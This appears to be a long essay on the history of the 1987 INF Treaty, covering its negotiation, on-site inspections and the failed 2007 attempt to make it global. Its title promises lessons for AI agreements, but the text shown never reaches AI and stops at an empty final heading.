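# The Collapse of the INF Treaty in 2019 and Its Lessons for Agreements on AI

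## The 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and never to build such missiles again. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987. It ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew. President Donald Trump had announced the decision in October 2018. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), his reasons were that Russia was breaking the treaty and that China, which had never joined, had an arsenal of the missiles the other two had given up. The Russian weapon in question was the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. It is a cruise missile, a powered missile that flies like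 an aircraft for most of its path.

### The SS-20 and NATO's answer

The treaty grew out of a Soviet weapon of the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union already had two older types of ballistic missile, the SS-4 and SS-5, aimed at Western Europe. (A ballistic missile is boosted by a rocket, then coasts along an arc to its target.) They could have devastated the continent but caused little public alarm. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history for the Brookings Institution, attributes this to the missiles' limitations. Each carried a single, rather inaccurate warhead. They used liquid fuel, which made them slow to prepare, and most were at fixed sites, so American reconnaissance had some chance of seeing a launch coming and NATO had some hope of striking first.

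Their replacement, the SS-20, removed most of that hope. It carried three warheads, used solid fuel and travelled on its own launch vehicle, and its crew could keep it hidden until they raised it to fire. Estimates of its range run from 4,000 to 5,000 km. It could reach most Western European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union, and China, Japan and South Korea from bases further east.

American officials worried less than their allies did because they thought that their intercontinental weapons, together with the shorter-range ones already in Europe, were deterrent enough. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the alarm in a speech in late 1977. In *Looking Back*, the American arms control specialist Rose Gottemoeller (2007) reconstructs the reasoning behind the European fear. If SS-20s struck Europe, NATO could answer with short-range weapons that could not reach Soviet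 territory, or it could ask the United States to fire its intercontinental missiles and accept a Soviet strike on American cities. A president might refuse the second option. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the question at the time was whether the United States would really "trade New York for Bonn", then the West German capital.

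NATO replied in its communiqué (1979) of 12 December 1979 with what became known as the dual-track decision. The United States would station 572 new single-warhead missiles in Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. It would also offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. West Germany did not want to be the only host, so Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to take cruise missiles too, while all the Pershing IIs went to West Germany. The Pentagon had no suitable cruise missile under development, so it adapted the Tomahawk, which the navy planned to fire from the sea, to launch from a truck.

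### Why mobile launchers on land frightened both sides

Soviet leaders considered the Pershing II the worst of the new weapons. The Americans put its range at 1,800 km, enough to reach about the western edge of Moscow from West Germany, while the Soviets put it at 2,400 km, enough to reach the whole city. Soviet leaders feared a quick strike that would kill them before they could order a reply. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that the missile was five minutes' flight from the capital, and that this was "like holding a gun to our head". He said the danger included a war started by an accident or a technical fault. The cruise missiles were much slower, but their flight path made them hard to detect and intercept.

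Each side faced weapons that it could not reliably find before launch, and it would have only minutes to react once ballistic missiles were fired. This was dangerous in a crisis because a government that doubts it can survive an attack has a reason to shoot first. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents from both governments, cites a description of these missiles as the ones "most likely to spur escalation to general nuclear war" from a local fight. It also notes that the Soviet military supported getting rid of them, despite objecting to parts of the treaty.

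The missiles' mobility also complicated the negotiations. An SS-20 in Siberia could not reach much of Western Europe, but its crew could move it back within range.

### From the zero option to a global ban

Reagan set out the American position, which became known as the "zero option", in a speech on 18 November 1981, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013). The United States would cancel its Pershing II and cruise missile deployments if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. By Gottemoeller's account, Reagan had asked for a proposal that would fit into a single sentence and sound like real disarmament, and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, supplied it, believing that Moscow would never accept. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap missiles already in the field in exchange for the United States giving up missiles it had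 not yet deployed. The Soviet news agency Tass called the proposal "a mere propaganda ploy", according to *Soviets pour scorn on Reagan call*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the time archived by Papers Past.

For two years the talks in Geneva made almost no progress. The Soviet side wanted to count British and French nuclear forces against the American total, which would have left no room for the new American missiles. In mid-1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise on what became known as the "walk in the woods". It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe, required the United States to give up the Pershing II, and let the Soviet Union keep up to 90 SS-20s in Asia. The Pentagon opposed it and Moscow showed no interest.

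Meanwhile, nearly three million people across Europe marched against the American missiles in October 1983. Bohlen and colleagues think Moscow was waiting for that opposition to stop the deployment. But the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in November, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power.

Gorbachev then dropped the Soviet conditions one after another. In October 1985 he stopped asking for compensation for British and French weapons. A year later, at his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, he offered to remove all the missiles from Europe if each side could keep 100 warheads, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. On 28 February 1987 he gave up the demand that any deal wait for agreement on intercontinental weapons and on Reagan's missile defence programme. He proposed instead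 "a separate agreement on this subject", as quoted in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), an oral history by American diplomats.

Accounts of why Gorbachev conceded so much differ partly in emphasis. Bohlen and colleagues doubt that the treaty would have come about without the NATO deployments, because the Soviet leadership preferred losing all its own missiles to living with the Pershing II. Gorbachev's recollections support that. The declassified papers also show a political motive. Three days before the February offer, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum that barely discussed Soviet security, except to say that the concessions would not harm it. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a bold Soviet move could produce any agreement before Reagan left office. The deployments probably explain why Moscow became willing to eliminate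 the missiles, and the American political calendar explains the timing of the offer.

Under the Reykjavik formula, Europe would have been free of the missiles while Japan and China still faced 100 Soviet warheads. Japan had anticipated this. When Moscow suggested in 1983 that it might move SS-20s from Europe to Siberia, the Japanese prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, used that year's summit of the leading industrial democracies to call for a worldwide ban. In a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Edward Rowny, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, recalled that Nakasone had cabled Reagan to ask for zero warheads globally. By his account, Secretary of State George Shultz objected that this would endanger a negotiation that was going well, but Reagan sided with the Japanese.

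China disliked the formula too. It opposed any pact that would harm "a third country", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan welcomes Soviet arms offer* reported. China, whose missiles would later help to end the treaty, was thus among the states pressing in 1987 for the widest possible ban, at least for the two superpowers.

A total ban would also be easier to verify, because any missile found anywhere would be a violation, whereas a limit of 100 warheads per side would require each side to count the other's. American officials made this argument to the Soviets. They also claimed the right to put their own 100 warheads in Alaska, within range of Soviet territory, which Moscow strongly disliked. In July 1987, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles*, Gorbachev accepted a "global double zero". The first zero covered missiles with ranges of 1,000 to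 5,500 km, and the second covered those of 500 to 1,000 km, which the treaty would call "shorter-range". He presented the change as a courtesy to Asian countries.

### What the treaty banned

The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) banned both parties from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Here, "intermediate-range missile" means any missile in that range. The ban applied worldwide and also covered launchers, the vehicles or fixed structures from which crews fire the missiles.

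The ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, despite the word "nuclear" in the treaty's name. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had wanted to keep some non-nuclear missiles of this class, but the president overruled him. The treaty did not require either side to destroy nuclear warheads. Before scrapping the missiles, each side could remove the warheads and guidance systems for use in other weapons.

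The treaty exempted missiles launched from ships, submarines and aircraft, whatever their range. Soviet negotiators had tried for years to include American aircraft based in Europe, but the United States refused because most of those aircraft had conventional roles and limits on them might have hampered its carriers in the Mediterranean. The treaty therefore allowed Tomahawks on ships but banned much the same missile on trucks. Because navies and air forces still had to test their missiles, it also allowed them to do so on land, from fixed launchers used only for tests.

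To check compliance, each side agreed to let the other inspect its missile bases and factories, which no earlier arms treaty between them had required. They also set up a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, to handle disputes.

The treaty had no expiry date, but Article XV let either party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice had to state what the events were, but the withdrawing party judged whether they were serious enough. The wording did not require the events to be the other party's doing, so a government could in principle cite the actions of a country outside the treaty.

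### What the two powers destroyed

The treaty came into force on 1 June 1988 and gave the parties three years to destroy the missiles it banned. By June 1991 they had destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, 2,692 in total. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 longer-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the United States destroyed 677 and 169. The gap in warheads was even wider, because each of the 654 SS-20s that the Soviet Union scrapped carried three, while every American missile carried one.

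Some of the Soviet concessions caused lasting resentment in Moscow. Soviet officials said that the SS-23, a new and highly mobile missile, could fly only 400 km and so fell below the treaty's lower limit. Shultz insisted on including it and Gorbachev gave way. The Soviet Union gave up 239 of the missiles, and Gorbachev drew a good deal of criticism from his own officers.

Both governments could accept these cuts because they kept their intercontinental weapons. During the Senate hearings of 1988, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed that the Soviet Union could simply retarget its long-range missiles on Europe, and said that the United States could do the equivalent. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, made a similar point about the SS-20's targets. The treaty removed a particularly dangerous means of attack but left the targets within reach of other missiles.

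The INF Treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain, France and China did not sign it, and neither did West Germany, which owned 72 older Pershing missiles. Washington would not negotiate about an ally's weapons, and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised separately to scrap them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its obligations passed to its successor states. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took an active part alongside the United States. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which also had former missile bases, did not attend the meetings, with the others' consent. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that Moscow could accept a treaty without Britain, France and China in 1987 because their nuclear forces were much smaller than the United States'. If Soviet intercontinental forces were enough to deter the United States, they were enough to deter those three countries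 too.

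## Inspections from 1988 to 2001 and what remained when they ended

American negotiators had asked for on-site inspection (visits by each side's inspectors to the other's military or industrial sites) for more than 30 years before the Soviet Union accepted it on any significant scale. Scott Ritter, a Marine Corps officer who was among the first American inspectors, attributes the long refusal to a fear that the inspectors would be spies (*A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today*, 2019). The nearest precedent was a 1986 agreement that let 35 states observe one another's large military exercises, which led to five inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed its two parties more than 340 in its first year, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* by Joseph Harahan. He was the historian of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon created in January 1988 to carry out the inspections.

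### Counting and destroying the missiles

Verification began with lists that the two sides exchanged when they signed the treaty, giving the locations and technical details of every banned missile and launcher they had held on 1 November 1987. The treaty, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, required them to update the lists within 30 days of its entry into force and every six months after that. They also had to report each movement of a missile between sites within 48 hours of its completion. These messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication posts in Washington and Moscow that worked around the clock.

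Baseline inspections between 1 July and 29 August 1988 let each side check the other's lists by visiting every declared site except missile factories. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 133 of these sites on the Soviet side and 31 on the American. Teams of ten compared what they found with the declarations, and Richter judges in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the teams generally confirmed the figures. Some teams also measured and weighed each type of missile, which gave later inspectors a standard for comparison.

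In the elimination inspections that followed, up to 20 inspectors watched crews burn, crush or blow up missile stages and cut airframes in half, using methods set by the treaty. The treaty also let each side dispose of up to 100 missiles in the first six months by launching them unarmed, and Soviet crews launched 72 SS-20s this way from bases in Siberia. Once a side had emptied a base and demolished or converted its missile shelters, the other side had 60 days to confirm this in a close-out inspection. Several former SS-20 bases became bases for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not ban.

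### Short-notice visits to declared sites

The fourth type of inspection was meant to catch cheating at the bases. Article XI allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, about 185 in all. The inspecting team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival at an agreed airport and named the site no sooner than four hours after landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop any missile or launcher from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there.

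The inspectors normally had 24 hours on the site. They could post people at the exits and look into any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item. They could not take photographs themselves, but could ask their escorts to take them, and each side kept a print. Their report had to stick to facts, leaving the two governments to decide whether those facts amounted to a violation.

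At the old SS-20 bases, inspectors needed to confirm that the canisters held SS-25s, not SS-20s. They could examine the canisters only from the outside, but radiation detectors helped them tell the two missiles apart because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one.

All these rights applied only within declared sites. The inspection protocol, printed in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, took each site's boundary from the exchanged lists. Richter describes the short-notice visits as "anytime, anywhere", which is roughly right about the timing but wrong about the place. If a government had hidden missiles at a depot it had never listed, the other side had no right to inspect it.

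In March 1987 the United States proposed visits on demand to any suspect facility, with no refusal allowed. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* accepted that the Soviets could in principle ask to see the CIA's headquarters, but expected "mutual restraint" to prevent it. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S* (1987) reported fears in Washington about letting dozens of Soviet inspectors into American military facilities, now that Moscow seemed ready to agree. The final treaty did not include the proposal, most likely because both sides were reluctant.

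### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The fifth type, portal monitoring, stationed inspectors permanently at a factory gate to check everything large enough to hold a banned missile. By Ritter's account, it was nearly left out of the treaty. American negotiators had insisted on it while Moscow meant to keep some SS-20s, but it seemed unnecessary once both sides agreed to scrap them all. Then, in November 1987, the Soviets declared that the second stage of the SS-25 was nearly identical to that of the SS-20. Richter puts the difference in length at a few centimetres. The factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25.

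The similarity between the SS-25 and the banned SS-20 offered an obvious way to cheat. The SS-25 left the factory by rail, sealed in a launch canister that could also have held the smaller SS-20, and a satellite would have seen only a railcar. Finding SS-20-sized stages at the plant would have proved little, since the legal SS-25 used one. The treaty allowed a new missile to have such a stage only if it had no more than one and that stage was not interchangeable with the SS-20's.

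The Soviet side had to send all large cargo out of the plant through a single exit with one road and one railway line, and declare each large shipment before it reached the exit. Up to 30 American inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold a banned ballistic missile or its longest stage, they let it go. If it was big enough but the plant had declared that it held no missile, they could look inside, and the Soviet side had to show that any large crate did not contain a banned missile or stage.

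Inspectors could measure and weigh the canister of a declared SS-25 and X-ray its contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened. The hosts uncovered the front end and left the missile in place while the inspectors measured the length and diameter of its stages. According to Ritter, the inspectors picked these occasions at random, so anyone smuggling out an SS-20 could not have known which canisters would be opened. The inspectors never entered the factory. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter on foot, in shifts, according to a chapter of Harahan's history that the Federation of American Scientists republished as *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

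The equipment was slow to arrive, so for months the inspectors used clipboards and measuring tape, and squeezed into railcars beside the canisters. They soon gave up on the rail scales, which were too hard to maintain. The Americans did not consider CargoScan, the X-ray machine intended to scan every departing missile, ready until February 1990. Soviet officials disagreed that it was ready, objecting to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. In March they sent missiles out without letting the Americans scan them.

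The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* recalls this as the "Votkinsk missile crisis". Secretary of State James Baker complained to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent specialists to the plant, who settled the matter after five days of meetings. The machine was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. (Richter places the dispute in 1989, but CargoScan was still far from finished that June.)

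The Soviet Union had its own post at Magna, Utah, outside a Hercules company plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The United States had no factory assembling missiles that resembled banned ones, but the treaty named this plant instead, so each side had a plant to monitor. The first 22 Soviet inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988 and waited until 5 July to start work out of respect for the American holiday. They installed scales but no X-ray machine. Both posts would have closed if, after the first two years, neither side had assembled missiles resembling banned ones for a year, but Votkinsk kept making SS-25s, so the posts stayed open.

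Neither post was designed to catch cruise missiles. The clause applied to the assembly of ballistic missiles, and the weight and size limits at Votkinsk were those of a banned ballistic missile, which is far heavier than a cruise missile. Longer inspections would therefore not necessarily have caught the 9M729.

### How many inspections, and why they stopped

The two sides carried out 1,391 inspections in total, 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). Four weeks before the inspections ended, the Russian general Sergei Burutin gave lower figures of 770 American and 440 Russian inspections, according to Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001). Inspections in those last four weeks cannot explain the difference of 81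 American and 100 Russian inspections, because the quota was ten a year.

The two governments were probably counting different things. Richter gives just over 400 American inspections by the end of May 1991, and the quotas allowed only about 125 more after that. The American total of 851 must therefore include several hundred events of some other kind, perhaps crew changes at Votkinsk. The State Department's totals are better to use because they cover the whole regime, but they do not mean that American teams made 851 separate visits to Soviet bases.

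The ban was permanent, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years, three for destroying the missiles and ten more. Neither the treaty nor the White House's 1988 explanation of the verification rules (Reagan Library, 1988) gives a reason for the ten. The explanation lists the aims as confidence, deterrence and timely detection, and only mentions inspections "for 10 years afterward". The negotiators' reasoning has to be inferred from what they wrote. The falling inspection quotas suggest that they expected the visits to matter less each year, as the listed sites emptied and a secret revival of the old missiles became harder. Both governments also had reasons to want foreign officers out of their military sites eventually. Richter notes that early official assessments in the United States were confident that intelligence alone could monitor compliance.

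Some people doubted from the start that inspectors were the main safeguard. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a January 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, called inspection "oversold" and argued that Reagan needed it for political reasons because he had spent years calling earlier treaties unverifiable. On that view, losing the inspectors in 2001 would matter little. The verification expert John Russell was less comfortable when inspections ended. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) quotes him as observing that the treaty would have to survive indefinitely without the security of regular visits.

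On 14 December 2000, in Geneva, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed an amendment to the 1989 agreement that governed inspection procedures. Their joint statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *START, INF* (2000), describes "principles and procedures" for ending the portal monitoring. The amendment left the end date unchanged at midnight on 31 May 2001, as the INF Treaty had always set it. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reported that American inspectors could stay at the Votkinsk gate, but only under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. There was no monitoring at Magna under START I.

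### What was left after May 2001

The two sides now monitored each other mainly through national technical means, the treaty's term for a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. Article XII forbade each side to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them, apart from normal military cover during training and operations. Until 1991 at the latest, either side could also ask the other to open the roofs of its shelters for long-range mobile missiles and leave them open until 12 hours after the request, so that satellites could see inside.

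Satellites can find a new base or a launcher parked in the open, and radar can follow a missile in flight, but neither can show what is inside a canister. The treaty's definition of range also made banned cruise missiles hard to identify from flight tests. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, but a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly, in its standard design mode, before its fuel ran out. A government could therefore fly a banned cruise missile only 300 km, and the flight would not reveal the violation.

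Satellite images and intercepted signals were also harder to use in an argument than inspection reports. After an inspection, both teams held the same report with agreed measurements. Images and signals belonged to the country that had collected them, and showing them to the other side might reveal how it had done so.

The two sides still owed each other notifications. The six-monthly updates were to continue for the life of the treaty, and each party had to give ten days' notice before launching certain research rockets. But each government reported its own holdings and could leave out a secret missile. Without inspectors to check them, the reports were useful mostly for avoiding misunderstandings about activity that both sides admitted to.

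The Special Verification Commission also survived, and any party could call a meeting. Its job was to resolve questions of compliance and agree on ways to make the treaty work better, and it had done a good deal of the latter. Its early sessions settled how inspectors would work, and it drew on what they learned at the two factory gates when it agreed on procedures in December 1989. The parties amended these procedures 16 times. After 1991, the commission worked out how four Soviet successor states would share the Soviet Union's treaty duties. It held its 26th session in December 2000.

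It had less success with Russia's repeated complaints in 2000 about Hera, a rocket that the United States had assembled from two stages of an old Minuteman II intercontinental missile and used as a target in missile defence tests. Hera flew about 1,000 km, and the Russian negotiator Gennady Khromov argued that this made it a new intermediate-range missile. The American side relied on a clause that permitted booster rockets for research if they served only to test objects other than themselves. Khromov replied that the clause was meant to cover only payloads sent into the upper atmosphere. The clause does not mention that restriction, which favours the American reading, but Moscow was not satisfied and the complaint was still open when the inspections ended.

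The commission had no judge and no vote, so an accused party could dispute the accusation indefinitely. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, an analysis from a British defence institute, notes that the treaty also gave the commission no procedure for ordering an inspection in response to a specific suspicion. The parties could have negotiated one at any time, but they had not done so when the commission met over the 9M729 in 2016 and 2017.

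## Missiles outside the treaty and the failed attempt of 2007 to widen it

During the inspection years, other countries were building the kinds of missiles that the two parties were destroying. In 1999 American air force intelligence listed five states pursuing ballistic missiles with ranges above 1,000 km: China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran. Only China had deployed any. Later assessments in the same series, cited in *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019), reported that North Korea, Pakistan and Iran had also deployed them by 2003.

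Such missiles could reach Russia from several of these countries but could not reach the continental United States from any of them. That probably explains why Moscow complained 13 years before Trump did about outside states, which had not joined the treaty and so were free to build the missiles it banned. Stephen Rademaker, a former American official, gave Congress the same explanation. He said Russian officials had told him they wanted to be rid of the treaty, and he named China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan as the neighbours whose missiles Russia could not match. But Rademaker (2014) also noted in *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* that Russian technology had contributed significantly to the Iranian and North Korean programmes, and that North Korea had then helped Pakistan.

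### Ivanov's approaches to Rumsfeld and Gates

In January 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, visited Washington and asked his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, how the United States would react if Russia left the treaty. The Financial Times reported the conversation in March, but accounts of Rumsfeld's answer conflict. The newspaper's Russian sources said that he "did not care", which the Pentagon denied (Lewis, *So Long, INF?*, 2005). According to UPI (2006), the suggestion surprised Rumsfeld, who said he saw no reason why leaving would be in Russia's interest. A Moscow newspaper speculated that Rumsfeld had brought up the treaty first and that Ivanov was only answering him (Arms Control Wonk, *Did Rumsfeld Propose Changes to the 1987 INF Treaty?*, 2005). The Pentagon confirmed only that the subject had come up. The Financial Times's Russian sources also said that a Russian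 foreign ministry delegation later withdrew the proposal, which may mean that the foreign and defence ministries disagreed.

Ivanov tried again in February 2007, at a NATO meeting in Seville with Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates. Gates described the meeting to a Senate committee in 2015. Ivanov complained that only the United States and Russia could not have these missiles, and said Russia would not point new ones at the West. It would put them "in the south and in the east, meaning Iran and China", in Gates's words, reported in the Washington Free Beacon's *Gates*. Gates was not sure he believed this, and told Ivanov the United States would not support ending the treaty.

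Russian officials had made the same complaint in public since 2005, and in February 2007 they pressed it harder. Ivanov told members of the Russian parliament that signing the treaty had been "the gravest mistake". President Vladimir Putin then told the Munich security conference that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel had such missiles, and that Russia had to think about its own security. He left out China, which had more of them than any of the six. Ivanov included China when he spoke on the sidelines, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Questions INF, Again* (2007). Putin probably left China out for diplomatic reasons, since Russia and China were then drafting a treaty on space weapons together.

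### The quarrel over missile defence

Russia had another grievance at the time, an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. The United States said they were for stopping Iranian missiles, but Moscow believed they were aimed at Russia. Moscow had also resented the American withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences since 1972.

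On 15 February 2007 the chief of the Russian General Staff, Yury Baluyevsky, said that a party could leave the INF Treaty if it had convincing evidence that it needed to, and that Russia had such evidence (RIA Novosti, *Russia may unilaterally quit INF Treaty*, 2007). He was paraphrasing Article XV, the treaty's withdrawal clause. According to a March commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2007), he also said that Russia's withdrawal would be inevitable if the Pentagon did not cancel its plans in Poland and the Czech Republic. On 16 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov was milder, saying that Baluyevsky had only described the facts and that Moscow had not made a final decision (Lavrov, *Russian Minister of Foreign Affairs Sergey Lavrov on START and CFE*, 2007). He added that Russia had also been concerned when the Americans left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

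Russian officials were thus citing Iran's missiles as a reason to leave the INF Treaty while dismissing them as a reason for American interceptors. The two positions are compatible, because the interceptors were meant for long-range missiles, which Moscow thought Iran would not have for at least 15 years, whereas Ivanov was talking about shorter-range missiles that could already reach Russia. But the combination made people doubt what Russia wanted. Jane Vaynman, writing on Arms Control Wonk, leaned towards the view that the talk of withdrawal was a response to the interceptors, and she quoted another analyst who asked whether it was a bargaining chip. These interpretations have some merit, because Washington could cancel its interceptors but could not make Iran or China give up their missiles.

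### The joint appeal of October 2007

On 12 October 2007 Gates and the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, went to Moscow for talks on all the arms disputes between the two countries. Russia had asked to include the INF Treaty. *U.S., Russia Swap Arms Ideas* (Boese) reports that Putin said before the meeting that the treaty should become "global in scope". He warned that unless other countries accepted the same obligations, it would be hard for Russia to stay in the treaty while states "in our near vicinity" developed such weapons. An October commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2007) quotes the warning at length.

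Anderson and Nelson write that Russia had asked the United States to end the treaty jointly. Washington refused but agreed to raise the idea of bringing in other countries. For the Americans, this was a way to keep Russia in the treaty without giving up much.

The two governments presented their appeal at the UN General Assembly on 25 October. They called on "all interested countries" to discuss giving the treaty "a global character" by renouncing the missiles it banned, destroying any they had and ending the programmes that produced them. The United Nations' *Joint United States-Russian Statement on the Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range* (2007) includes no deadline or forum for the discussion. The two governments offered to work with interested countries against the spread of the missiles, but offered nothing to countries that gave up their own.

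The two ambassadors who introduced the appeal presented it somewhat differently, according to the record of the United Nations' *First Committee 17th meeting* (2007). Vitaly Churkin of Russia called it a "paradoxical situation" that a treaty with no expiry date restrained only a few states, and spoke of an agreement that would make its rules universal. Christina Rocca of the United States talked about the dangers of missile proliferation and hoped that others would "join us", but did not mention a new agreement.

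### Russia's outline of a treaty for all

Lavrov developed the idea on 12 February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that negotiates arms treaties, where he circulated the "basic elements" of an agreement that any state could join. The Acronym Institute's *Draft Text on eliminating intermediate and shorter range missiles, proposed by Russia* (2008) reproduces all ten articles, most of them a sentence long. Members would immediately stop producing and flight-testing intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, and would destroy all those they had, along with the launchers and supporting equipment, by a date to be agreed. The agreement would last indefinitely.

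The outline left almost everything else "subject to an agreement", including the rules for counting missiles, data exchange, methods of destruction, verification, and the conditions for entry into force. The definitions could follow those of the INF Treaty. It did not mention a right to withdraw, although Moscow had spent much of the previous year discussing its own right to leave the existing treaty.

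The gaps may not have mattered much at this stage, because Lavrov offered the outline informally, for study. In the same speech he formally submitted a draft treaty against weapons in space. China co-sponsored the space treaty but not the missile proposal.

Accounts of how governments reacted to the 2007 appeal differ. Lavrov (2008), in *Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov speech to the CD*, said that most of the international community had welcomed it and that some states were not prepared to support it "for various reasons". He named none of them. Two days later a State Department official said that no government had responded publicly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Pushes Pacts as U.S. Kills Satellite*. Both statements may be true if governments welcomed the appeal only in private.

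The same official called Lavrov's proposal "well-intentioned" but said a "one-size-fits-all treaty" would not work in regions as complicated as South Asia and the Middle East. Less than four months after the joint appeal, the United States did not support the only attempt to turn it into a treaty.

The choice of forum did not help either, because the conference worked by consensus and had not produced a treaty since 1996. In 2007 every member except China, Iran and Pakistan was ready to accept a compromise programme of work. Russia was complaining about missiles that all three had, and any of them could block negotiations on a ban. Lavrov called again for a detailed discussion of the outline in March 2009 (UN Geneva, 2009), but no outside state ever joined a wider ban.

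### Why no outside state joined

In 1987 each side gave up missiles in exchange for the removal of those that threatened it, which rid Moscow of the Pershing II and Western Europe of the SS-20. By 2007 neither the United States nor Russia had any such missiles left to trade. A country that joined would have had to destroy its own, while the two original parties could offer at most a firmer promise to keep doing what the INF Treaty already required of them.

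Other new members might have offered more. Pakistan would have gained something if India had also given up its missiles. But India had to consider China as well as Pakistan, and China faced missiles on American ships and aircraft, which the ban would not have covered. Each government could reasonably have waited for another to go first, and China, at the end of the chain, had little reason to join. A rule that the treaty would take effect only once named rivals had all joined might have ended the waiting, but China would still have faced the American missiles at sea and in the air.

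The exemption for missiles launched from ships and aircraft also made the ban unequal. Anderson and Nelson point out that states such as Iran and North Korea built missiles because they could not afford advanced strike aircraft. Joining the ban would have meant giving up their main means of hitting a distant enemy, while the United States would have kept several. Anderson and Nelson conclude that China and the other states with such programmes were uninterested in dismantling them or flatly opposed, partly because the missiles deterred the United States and Russia.

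Ron Huisken, a former Australian official, expected outside states to attack the plan as another set of rules dividing the haves from the have-nots, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and bars all its other members from having nuclear weapons. Huisken (2008) argued in *Globalising the INF Treaty* that a global INF ban would let the states with intercontinental missiles keep them. A country that wanted its own nuclear deterrent would have to skip intermediate-range missiles and go straight to an intercontinental missile or a submarine, both far harder to build. He thought some governments might agree to join only if the big powers also gave up their intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles.

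That would have been a real inducement, but Washington and Moscow both relied on those weapons to deter each other and were never likely to offer it. It is hard to think of a smaller inducement that would have worked. NATO had brought the Soviet Union to negotiate by deploying missiles of its own, and the INF Treaty now prevented both parties from doing the same to anyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members help with civil nuclear power, and the nearest equivalent would have been help with space rockets. Space rockets and missiles share much of their technology, so this help would have spread the missiles the treaty was meant to stop.

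In February 2007 Gottemoeller suggested that the United States and Russia could bring countries like China into the treaty or agree on exceptions for specific projects, according to Vaynman (2007). Russia might have extended the range of one missile, for example, and the United States might have tested medium-range missiles for its defence programme. Such exceptions would have weakened the ban, but they would have met Russia's complaint with only the consent of the existing parties.

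### Whether Moscow meant it

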